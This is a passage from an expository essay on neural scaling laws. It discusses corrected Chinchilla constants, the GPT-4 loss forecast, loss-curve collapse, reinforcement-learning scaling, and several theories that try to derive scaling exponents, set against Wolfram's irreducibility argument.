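| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
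| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.066 | 0.163 | 1.92 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.083 | 0.134 | 1.91 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so doubling the parameters doubles the computation. The loss falls by 0.018, which is less than 1 percent of the total, or 7 percent of the part above the floor. At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14.4 percent. Doubling the parameters raises this to about 14.7 percent.

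Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same compute. Gopher's extra parameters lower the size term, but its smaller training set raises the data term by much more.

### How uncertain the constants are

As the table shows, the formula gives a lower loss for doubling Chinchilla's training text than for doubling its parameters, though both take the same amount of compute. If that were right, Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text, but its designers had chosen its size to make the best use of their compute budget.

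Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the problem to the fit. They recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper, using the position of each dot to find the model's size and compute, and its colour to find the loss. Fitting the same formula to these points gave quite different constants:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For Chinchilla this gives a loss of 1.97, close to the original 1.94, but the floor is higher and the data term is less than half as large. With the new constants, doubling either the text or the parameters lowers the loss by about the same amount, 0.017, as expected for a well-balanced model. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The new ones imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues used.

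Two mistakes explain the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program stopped before finding the best constants, because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. This second mistake also made the results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

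Even the corrected constants are individually uncertain. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value of 2,085. This uncertainty matters little within the range of the data, because a larger B combined with a larger exponent gives almost the same curve. Differences between the constants matter more outside that range. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.80 and the corrected ones give 1.88. The original forecast is below the corrected formula's minimum loss, so no model could reach it if that formula is right.

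### Forecasts made before the result

A formula with five adjustable constants can fit a set of finished runs well and still fail to predict the next one. A correct prediction made before a large run is much stronger evidence that the regularity continues than a good fit to finished runs.

Chinchilla was a test of this kind. From runs at much smaller budgets, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better for the same compute. Chinchilla reached a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a text collection. This confirmed that the smaller model would do better, but it didn't test a forecast of the loss itself. Chinchilla also used a better version of the training algorithm and stored its weights more precisely, so the change in size doesn't account for all of the improvement.

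OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a loss floor to models trained in the same way as GPT-4, with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results, and reports that the forecast was highly accurate. OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders must rely on its account of the timing.

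The forecast succeeded partly because of engineering. OpenAI says it put much of its effort into making training methods behave predictably across scales, because tuning a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error is impractical. The forecast therefore shows that a well-prepared series of models can follow a predictable curve, but it is weaker evidence about carelessly trained models.

### Loss curves with a common shape

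Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) extend the regularity from the final loss to the entire course of training in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves and the contents of small images, giving each model the amount of training that made the best use of its compute. They then subtracted the estimated floor from each loss curve, divided the remainder by its final value, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The rescaled curves for models of different sizes lay almost exactly on top of each other, which they call collapse.

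A short calculation shows how power laws can produce this. Suppose that, in suitable units, a model with p parameters has the following loss after t tokens:

L = L₀ + t^−μ + p^−ν

If the length of training makes the best use of the compute, the token term at the end of training is r = ν/μ times the parameter term. After a fraction x of the training, the token term is larger than its final value by a factor of x^−μ, while the parameter term is the same as at the end. The loss above the floor, divided by its final value, is therefore

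(r·x^−μ + 1) / (r + 1)

The number of parameters cancels out. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, r is about 1.21. Halfway through training, the loss above the floor would be 12 percent higher than at the end for a model of any size.

This explanation works when the learning rate stays constant. When the learning rate falls during training, the curves no longer follow simple power laws, but Qiu and colleagues found that they collapsed even more tightly. Curves from models of different sizes then differed by less than the loss curves of one model trained with different random seeds. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the falling learning rate, which suppresses random fluctuations, and to dividing each curve by its own final loss, which removes much of the random variation between runs.

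Because of that division, the common curve gives the shape of a loss curve but not its height, so forecasting the final loss still requires a scaling law or the early part of the run being forecast.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at the AI hardware company Cerebras showed in *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) that the effect also occurs in practical language models. The curves collapsed when models had the same number of tokens per parameter, learning-rate schedule and averaging time in the training algorithm (roughly, how long past updates continue to influence the weights). Their own family of models, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, met these conditions, but Meta's Llama 2 models didn't, and the Llama 2 curves have different shapes.

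Bergsma and colleagues got the best match by dividing by the final loss without subtracting a floor. This doesn't fully agree with the calculation above, which requires subtracting it, and suggests the theory is still incomplete.

The common shape is useful even without an exact theory, because a team can compare a large run with it during training. In one run of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical fault caused the curve to begin departing from the expected shape well before the loss visibly rose. The team also used the shape to stop unpromising trial runs early.

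Collapse also bears on Wolfram's claim that people can make a system predictable only by giving up some of its power. Qiu and colleagues found that choosing a worse learning rate or the wrong amount of data spoiled the collapse, sometimes even when the final losses of small models hardly differed. Bergsma and colleagues also saw collapse when they had chosen the settings well. So the models that use their compute best also have the most predictable loss. Wolfram's trade-off could still apply to a network's detailed behaviour, which the loss curve doesn't describe.

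### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Developers now usually follow training on text with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The model writes answers to problems, and training makes answers that earned a reward more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a scaling law for this stage. They measured the share of attempts at unseen mathematics problems that were correct, which can't rise above 1, so they used an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

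R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. For a larger model, they accurately predicted the success rate up to 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000.

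This is weaker evidence than a forecast from separate small models. The fit uses early data from the same run it predicts, and a success rate that has risen smoothly for so long may be unlikely to leave that trend soon. Khatri and colleagues also had some freedom in how they fitted the data. They chose the S-shaped curve because it gave more stable results than a power law, and left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours for a similar reason.

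The fits seem most useful for choosing between training methods. Some methods that looked better at first had a lower ceiling, and engineers could see this from the fitted curve before a long run ended. Even a seemingly minor change, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices made training unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. The forecasts apply only to methods that stay stable, and engineers have to find these by experiment.

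### Tuning small models for large ones

Engineers also use small models to predict good settings for large ones. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, because each unit adds up more inputs, so the same change to every weight can have a larger combined effect. Maximal update parametrization (μP) adjusts the learning rates and the sizes of the starting weights to compensate. The best base learning rate then stays about the same across widths, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Bergsma and colleagues used a later version that also works across different numbers of layers.

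The compute saving is large because tuning requires many trial runs. If the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the training text, and so a hundredth of the compute. Fifty trials at that size use half as much compute as a single run of the large model. The trials provide a good setting for the large model but not its final weights, and forecasting its loss still requires a scaling law.

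### What a forecast costs

The table compares the cost of these forecasts with the cost of the training they concern.

| What engineers wanted to know | Where the forecast came from | Compute relative to the target run | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better size for Gopher's budget | Models trained at nine fixed budgets | About 1/190 for the largest budget | Advance prediction |
| GPT-4's final loss | Smaller models trained in the same way | At most 1/10,000 per run | Advance prediction, according to OpenAI |
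| The shape of a loss curve at 3.3 billion parameters | A model with 111 million parameters | About 1/1,000 | Comparison of finished runs |
| A learning rate for a model ten times larger | Small trial runs | 1/100 per trial | Setting chosen in advance |
| Success rate after 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | The first half of the same run | 1/2 | Later part of the run held back |
| Success rate after 45,000 GPU-hours in a larger model | The start of the same run | About 1/3 | Later part of the run held back |

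Ratios based on single runs understate the compute needed for forecasting, because engineers need several runs to fit a curve. Even a hundred test runs of the largest permitted size would have used only 1 percent of GPT-4's compute, but the extra runs matter a lot in reinforcement learning. The whole study by Khatri and colleagues took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about four times as much as its largest run. Much of that work went into finding a good training method, though, which other developers can use without repeating the search.

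The GPT-4 forecast is a shortcut in the sense relevant to irreducibility. OpenAI predicted a single number about the outcome of a long computation using a small fraction of the compute needed to run it. OpenAI could not have used the same small models to find GPT-4's weights or its answer to a particular question. The forecast is therefore compatible with the full process being irreducible, just as a predictable share of black cells is compatible with rule 30 being irreducible.

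Reducibility in the strict sense depends on how the work grows, so a single ratio can't show that the loss is reducible. Extending a fitted curve to a model a thousand times larger takes no extra computation, but the forecast becomes less reliable, as the two sets of Chinchilla constants show. To keep the error small, engineers may need larger test runs for larger models, and a handful of forecasts are too few to show how quickly those runs would have to grow.

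### Where the curves stop applying

The constants in a scaling law depend on the kind of model, the dataset and the training method. Kaplan and colleagues note that some of theirs also depend on how the text is divided into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. The advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data seems more stable. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on other datasets, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for program code, close to the 0.49 they had found for their main dataset. They expected this to hold as long as training doesn't go through the data more than once, which becomes harder to ensure as models outgrow the supply of good text.

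Curves can also bend within the measured range. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the small, middle and large runs on their curve of best losses and got different slopes. They left this out of their main analysis, but noted that the best models for very large amounts of compute might be even smaller than they had predicted. The five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter in Besiroglu and colleagues' data, all below 0.4, had far higher losses than other runs with similar compute, and the formula fit them poorly.

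Kaplan and colleagues' original formulas must eventually fail because they would let the loss fall towards zero. The researchers saw no flattening in their data but said that it had to come. If it begins beyond the range of the small runs, researchers can't tell where from those runs alone.

### Small exponents and slow returns

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that scaling laws limit language models even where the laws hold. They compare the exponents with those of established methods in scientific computing. The error of a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous for language models, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much of the resource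 being scaled. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute, it takes about a million times as much compute. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling up cannot make language models reliable enough for science.

They acknowledge that an exponent of 0.1 is good for such a difficult problem. Text has so many dimensions that the grid methods used in physics would need extremely high precision to match that exponent. But they think this doesn't help anyone who has to pay for the improvement.

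The comparison wrongly treats the whole loss as error. Most of it may be the floor, the part that would remain even for a perfect predictor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all are close to 0.05 when researchers fit a power law without a floor. At that exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. For the part of the loss above the floor, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give an exponent of about 0.154, so halving that part takes about 90 times as much compute, or about 50 times with the corrected constants. That is still much more than Monte Carlo needs to halve its error.

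Coveney and Succi themselves call the loss a pseudo-metric, because a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better predictions and zero loss may not even be desirable. That weakens their conclusion about reliability, since a slow fall in the loss doesn't determine how quickly mistakes on a particular scientific task will decrease. Their argument explains why each further improvement in loss requires so many resources, but it gives no reason to doubt the forecasts, because a slow improvement can be as predictable as a fast one.

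### Whether these are laws

Simon and colleagues treat scaling laws as part of their evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging. They compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke, which scientists found as regularities in measurements and explained only later. On this view, it is normal for scientists in a young field to have a reliable formula before they can explain why it holds.

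In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) accepts that deep learning has regularities, including the improvement with more compute, but writes that predictions from them typically apply "only within closely related settings". No regularity in deep learning applies across settings as different as those covered by the law of gravity, which governs both a falling stone and the orbit of the Moon.

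Nguyen is right about the difference in scope, but his standard would exclude some of the laws on the other list. Hooke's law holds that the force on a spring is proportional to how far it stretches. It fails if someone pulls too hard, and its constant has to be measured separately for each spring. Engineers still rely on it. Similarly, a scaling law's form carries over from one family of models to another, but its constants don't. A more important difference is that engineers can test a spring until it deforms and then stay below that limit, whereas developers use scaling laws to make predictions about models larger than any they have tested.

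The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, ask whether any result could prove a scaling law wrong. They distinguish the claim that loss falls as a power of compute from the claim that new abilities appear unpredictably as loss falls. They consider only the first claim falsifiable, because the loss curve could flatten. But they call that claim "empirically uninteresting", since people care about loss mainly because they expect lower loss to bring new abilities.

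When a scaling formula includes a floor, E, a curve that levels off is weaker evidence against the formula, because researchers can raise their estimate of E and keep the same kind of formula. The claim becomes properly testable when they fix the constants before the large run, as OpenAI says it did for GPT-4.

The claim is of practical interest, because Chinchilla reached a lower loss than Gopher with the same compute, which mattered to anyone paying for a large training run. The law is also relevant to irreducibility, however loss relates to abilities, because it shows that at least one property of a very complicated computation can be forecast with relatively little compute. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines its exponent, and no theory can reliably derive a realistic model's exponent from its data and architecture.

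## Theories that try to derive scaling laws

Wolfram doubts that machine learning will ever have a general mathematical theory, so a successful derivation of scaling laws would help show how far his doubt is justified.

### A proposed mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues expect a mathematical theory and think that parts of it already exist. They call it "learning mechanics", because training moves a network's weights step by step, much as forces move an object. The group includes Eric Michaud and Blake Bordelon, who have both worked on derivations of scaling laws. It relies on five lines of evidence:

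- Theorists can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn. A network without nonlinear functions, for example, can learn the strongest patterns in its data first.
- The mathematics often becomes simpler for an imaginary network with infinitely many units, as it does for a gas with infinitely many molecules.
- Some measured quantities follow simple formulas. Scaling laws are the best-known case, and another formula describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights during training.
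- Theory can explain how to adjust some training settings, such as the learning rate, when a network's size changes.
- Networks with different designs often perform about equally well and develop similar internal representations.

Most of this evidence concerns aggregate statistics, which combine many weights or many examples. Simon and colleagues focus on aggregates because they think the most regular quantities are usually aggregates, though they warn that most aggregates don't follow a simple law. They don't want a theory that describes everything, which they compare to a map as large as the world.

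This choice avoids much of the conflict with Wolfram, who also expects some aggregates to be predictable. But Simon and colleagues want a single theory that covers not only the loss but also the important properties of a network's internal representations and final weights, where Wolfram's doubts are stronger.

They respond to five objections: that decades of work have produced no theory, that theorists understand only very primitive networks, that a low-level theory misses high-level behaviour, that the field needs a theory of data instead, and that AI will understand itself before people do. They don't discuss irreducibility by name. They answer the first objection by pointing out that the field now has many more researchers and much more successful systems to measure. This is a good reason to expect faster progress if a theory exists, but Wolfram argues that no such theory exists for most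 mechanisms.

Simon and colleagues propose testing any explanation of scaling laws by whether it can predict the exponents from first principles. No current theory does so reliably.

### Skills learned in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a language model learns separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. One skill might be continuing a sequence of numbers. They also assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that how often a skill is needed to predict text falls as a power of the skill's rank.

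Suppose that each prediction depends on exactly one skill, and number the skills from most to least used. The share of predictions that need skill k is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes all the shares add up to 1. Let b be the average loss on a prediction when the network lacks the necessary skill, and c the lower loss when it has it. A network that has learned the first n skills then has the loss

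L_n = c + (b − c) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + p_{n+3} + …)

For large n, the sum of k^−(α+1) over the missing skills is close to the area under that curve from n to infinity, which is n^−α / α. So the loss falls toward c as a power law, with the excess over c proportional to n^−α.

The table gives the share of predictions that need a skill the network still lacks, for two values of α. The smaller value is the exponent Michaud and colleagues measured in real language models.

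| Skills learned | α = 1 | α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 54% |

With the smaller exponent, most predictions depend on rare skills, and halving the loss above the floor takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

The model also explains how abrupt learning can produce a smooth curve. When a network already has n skills, the next one removes about α/n of the remaining loss above the floor. With α = 1, the hundred-and-first skill removes about 1 percent. Each skill is still learned all at once, but the resulting drops in total loss become too small to see. This may also be why the error of Wolfram's small arrays fell in visible jumps, since a small system has few components to average over.

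To derive a scaling law for model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill uses the same number of parameters. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the exponent for parameters is also α. For data, they assume that a network learns a skill once it has seen a fixed number of examples of it. With D examples, skill k appears about D × p_k times, so the last skill to reach the threshold has a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The exponent for data is therefore α/(α+1), which is smaller than the exponent for parameters.

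### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task that satisfies their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one the network must report whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. Extra input bits specify the subtask. The subtasks' frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. So the mechanism can produce smooth scaling, at least when the data have this structure.

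The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The quantization model can account for this if most tokens depend on many skills, but they acknowledge that it might be simpler to suppose that learning is gradual at every level. They also had only one training run at each size, so the sudden drops could be noise.

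They then tried to find the skills in the smallest Pythia model. For each of 10,000 tokens that it predicted well, they calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. They grouped tokens for which these effects were similar, assuming that the model used the same internal machinery for them. Many of the groups made sense to people, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. The size of the groups fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the model's scaling exponent implied −1.08. Michaud and colleagues estimated an uncertainty of 0.2 or more in this measurement, so the result is compatible with their theory but isn't a strong test of it.

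The expected value of −1.08 is doubtful. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) points out that Michaud and colleagues fitted the Pythia losses without a floor, although their derivation includes one. Adding a floor nearly doubles the scaling exponent. If the exponent is about 0.16, the group sizes should fall with an exponent of about −1.16, which is closer to the measured value. But the original agreement proved little, since one of its main inputs was this far off.

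The predicted relation between the two exponents matches the measurements less well. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants for the Chinchilla runs include a parameter exponent of 0.348, from which the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. For small transformers trained on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues found parameter and data exponents of 0.35 and 0.51 with one training method, and 0.50 and 0.41 with another. The model predicts data exponents of 0.26 and 0.33. In all three cases, the loss improves faster with data than the model predicts. Michaud and colleagues mention a possible reason. Larger networks also learn more efficiently, whereas their model treats parameters and data as separate limits.

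*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) tries to explain how the quanta arise from the data distribution. It uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. One limit of its model appears to reproduce the two exponents of the quantization model. The paper also suggests that networks learn the quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than strictly one after another. If so, the power law doesn't require networks to learn each skill abruptly.

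The derivation also doesn't depend on how a skill works internally, only on how often the skill is useful and how much loss it removes. The curve would be the same whether a skill was a readable mechanism, like adding by rotation, or one of Wolfram's "lumps of irreducible computation".

### Smooth surfaces and fixed features

Other explanations begin with the geometry of the data. Suppose someone approximates a smooth curve with straight segments. Using twice as many segments makes each one half as long, which reduces the gap between segment and curve to about a quarter. If the loss is proportional to the square of the gap, it falls to about a sixteenth.

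In d dimensions, halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions. If a network with N parameters can divide the data into a number of regions proportional to N, the loss above the floor therefore falls as N^(−4/d). Michaud and colleagues credit Sharma and Kaplan with this explanation of how the exponent depends on dimension. Here d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie, which researchers call the data manifold, rather than the number of values in each input. Photographs of one rigid object from every angle, for example, have millions of pixels but vary in only a few ways.

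The argument explains why exponents are small, since complicated data vary in many ways. But it predicts an exponent only if researchers can measure the dimension separately. Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, while Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, fitted without a floor, implies about 53. Barkeshli and colleagues also object that text consists of discrete tokens with no obvious manifold. A supporter could look for a manifold in the network's internal representations, which are continuous, but these depend on the network as well as the text.

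Kernel methods and random-feature models are less realistic than real networks, but they can be analyzed exactly. Their features are fixed, and training only sets the weight on each one. A real network behaves almost the same way if its weights barely change during training. With fixed features, theorists can split the error into separate contributions, one for each independent pattern in the data, and calculate how quickly each shrinks. If the contributions fall as a power of their rank, adding up those from patterns the model hasn't learned yet gives a power law, by the same arithmetic as in the quantization model.

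These calculations can accurately predict the test error of the simplified models. But language models develop new features during training, and Simon and colleagues note that theories with fixed features often overestimate how much data a real network needs. The calculations are therefore useful as worked examples of how a power law can arise, but not for predicting language models' exponents.

### Too many features for the available space

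A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and it has to represent many more features than the list has entries. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlap makes features interfere with each other. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) concludes that superposition can make the loss fall quickly as a power of model size for a wide range of data.

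Simple geometry suggests why, since two random directions in a space with m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling m halves the interference. If the loss above the floor is proportional to this overlap, the parameter exponent depends on how the number of parameters grows with m. When a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, the number of parameters grows roughly as m³ and the exponent is about 1/3, close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. But if only the width grows, the number of parameters grows as m² and the exponent is 1/2, so the agreement depends on how engineers enlarge the network.

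In this theory, the exponent comes mainly from the geometry of the network's representations, whereas in the quantization model it comes from how often each skill is needed to predict text. One way to compare the two theories is to change the data and see whether the exponent changes.

### Scaling laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues did this with data much simpler than text. They built a network of 8,192 points and linked about 53,000 randomly chosen pairs, so each point had about 13 neighbours. Each step of a random walk on this network goes to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current point. They treated the points as tokens and trained small transformers to predict the next point in these walks.

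Many theories trace scaling laws to power laws in the data, such as the one for word frequencies, where a few words are very common and most are rare. These random walks contain no such power law. All points have a similar number of neighbours, and the influence of earlier steps fades exponentially. The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Squared errors were about 7 times smaller for power-law fits than for exponential fits for parameters, and about 24 times smaller for data.

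Sampling error alone can produce a power law for data. A program could learn the walk by counting how often each point follows each other point. The errors in its estimated probabilities would be proportional to 1/√D, and the loss above the floor depends on the square of these errors, so it would fall as 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. The transformers improved more slowly than that. A theory therefore has to explain the particular exponent, not just the fact that the loss follows a power law.

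The power law in model size has no similarly simple explanation. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that good solutions are easier to find when training larger networks, so these networks reach the same loss in fewer steps. They add that small models often fail because training can't find a good solution, even though one exists. If so, better training methods for each size could change the law or even remove it. This account contradicts the quantization model, in which model size matters only because it limits how many skills a model can hold.

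They then moved towards real language in stages. They trained two-layer transformers on text generated by a model that predicts each token from only the previous one, then on text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and finally on educational web pages. The table gives the average exponents for runs with the same training settings.

| Source of the text | Estimated floor (nats) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
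|---|---|---|---|
| Model of token pairs | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web pages | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The data clearly affect the parameter exponent, which falls by almost half between the simplest text and real language. Most of this drop comes in the first step, and the last two values are the same within their spread.

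But the exponents don't depend only on the data. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the same web pages without maximal update parametrization, the parameter exponent was 0.35 instead of 0.50. They also used longer passages and larger batches in those runs, so the parametrization may not account for the whole difference. They call the comparison preliminary and note that their exponents also change with the range of sizes included in the fit. If such differences persist in larger models, a theory that uses only statistics of the text can't be complete.

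### Exponents from measured text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest to the test that Simon and colleagues propose. They consider models large enough, and trained for long enough, that only the amount of training text limits their performance. They suggest that more text helps mainly by letting the model use words from further back in a passage.

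Their derivation uses two properties of text. Tokens close together are correlated, since "New" makes "York" more likely, and the correlation fades with distance. Suppose it falls as n^−β for tokens n places apart. In a sample of P tokens, random coincidences produce false correlations of a size proportional to 1/√P. A real correlation stands out only if n^−β is larger than this noise, so the greatest useful distance is

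n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The other property is how much a longer context helps. A perfect predictor's uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as it sees more of the preceding text. Suppose the part above the floor falls as n^−γ, where n is now the number of preceding tokens. If a model makes good use of everything up to the distance n* and no use of anything further back, its loss above the floor is proportional to (n*)^−γ, or

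P^(−γ/(2β))

The formula has no constants that researchers can adjust to fit the loss of models trained on different amounts of text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185. A model trained on ten times as much text should look back about 3.7 times as far, and its loss above the floor should be about 35 percent lower. For WikiText, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141.

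They compared these predictions with transformers they trained from scratch on different amounts of the same text. On WikiText, the measured slope agreed with the prediction within the margin of error for all 8 points on the curve. On TinyStories, it agreed as long as they used no more than the first 10 of 12 points. They expected some disagreement with more text, once the useful distance approaches the longest passage the model can read.

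The theory implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide after a rescaling that uses only γ and β, and they approximately did. Cagnetta and colleagues also checked their assumption that models quickly learn to use the context within reach. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall scaling law, as the theory requires.

This is an impressive result for such a short derivation, but the match is less exact than it looks. The margins of error are 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.025 for WikiText, so the two predictions differ by only about 1.6 times their combined error. The experiment shows that the predicted exponents are about right, but it is much weaker evidence that the theory can predict how the exponent differs between kinds of text.

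Measuring γ also requires trained networks. Researchers can't find the uncertainty after 20 tokens by counting, because almost every passage of that length occurs only once. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated it from the losses of their best-trained models. Several kinds of model gave similar results, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But researchers have to train a good model before they can make the prediction, so they can't yet make it from the text alone.

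The power laws are also approximate. In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the first. Their formula describes the loss above a floor, but they rescaled the whole loss without subtracting the floor. Barkeshli and colleagues' results for Pythia show that ignoring a floor can change an exponent a lot, so the agreement may not extend to much larger datasets. The useful distance in Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can read passages of more than 100,000 tokens.

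The theory is compatible with scaling laws for random walks, but it doesn't explain them. The next step of a random walk depends only on the current point, so a longer context doesn't help. All the improvement comes from better use of a single token, a source of improvement that Cagnetta and colleagues assume is unimportant for language. Similar scaling curves for language and random walks can therefore have different causes.

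### What a derived exponent would explain

If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, a statistical property of language sets the rate at which loss falls with more training text. They derive this without reference to attention, layers or any particular algorithm. They assume that the network quickly learns to use nearby words, which they expect of many deep networks but not of shallow ones. Two networks could then have the same scaling exponent but work in completely different ways inside.

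Wolfram's exception for smooth aggregates allows this kind of success. He can accept a derivation of the loss and still deny that anyone will explain how networks process information. The variety of derivations even supports his comparison of training curves to an EEG. Discrete skills, smooth surfaces, overlapping features and a growing useful context can all produce power laws, so researchers can't infer a network's mechanism from the shape of its loss curve.

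Success would still rule out the broadest version of his conclusion. A formula that gave exponents for new datasets and new kinds of network would be a general mathematical theory of something developers measure and care about. It would also explain part of what a network does. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, for example, implies that a model trained on a given amount of text can't make much use of words beyond a certain distance. Anyone could test this without understanding the network's mechanism.

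The quantization model could also help explain how a network works. Michaud and colleagues write that if the model is correct, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta", or skills. But a list of skills would explain this only if people could understand each skill, and researchers have to look inside networks to find out whether they can.

An exponent is also only one part of a forecast. It determines how fast the loss falls toward its floor, but not the floor itself or the constant that multiplies the power law. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such constants to differ between architectures even when the exponents agree. A developer who knew the exponent in advance would still have to train small models to forecast the loss of a large one.

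## What repeated training runs share and where they differ

Scaling laws predict a network's loss without a term for the random seed, although changing the seed changes every weight in the trained network. Their predictions can be accurate only if the loss is nearly the same across seeds. Researchers can find out what else stays the same by training the same network many times with different seeds.

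### One changed weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how easily a small change during training can alter the result. They trained a small image classifier up to some point, made a copy, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both versions to the end. They used the same images in the same order for both and removed all other sources of randomness, so only the change could make the results differ.

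They compared the finished networks mainly by the loss barrier between them, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. If both networks lie in the same valley of the loss, the loss stays low along the whole line, so a rise means they have settled in different valleys.

Changing the starting weights by 0.01 percent of their size before training led to a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5 percent of training. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10 percent of the starting size left any barrier.

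Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units of a network along with all their connections rearranges the weights without changing the function. Kwok and colleagues therefore rearranged the units of one network to match the other as closely as they could, but this didn't lower the barriers. They also found that averaging the two classifiers' outputs helped more when their internal representations differed more, as one would expect if the classifiers made different mistakes.

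Networks were less sensitive when they were wider and shallower, or when their learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but even combining the two didn't remove the sensitivity. Networks already trained on another task were much more stable, although longer earlier training sometimes made language models more sensitive again.

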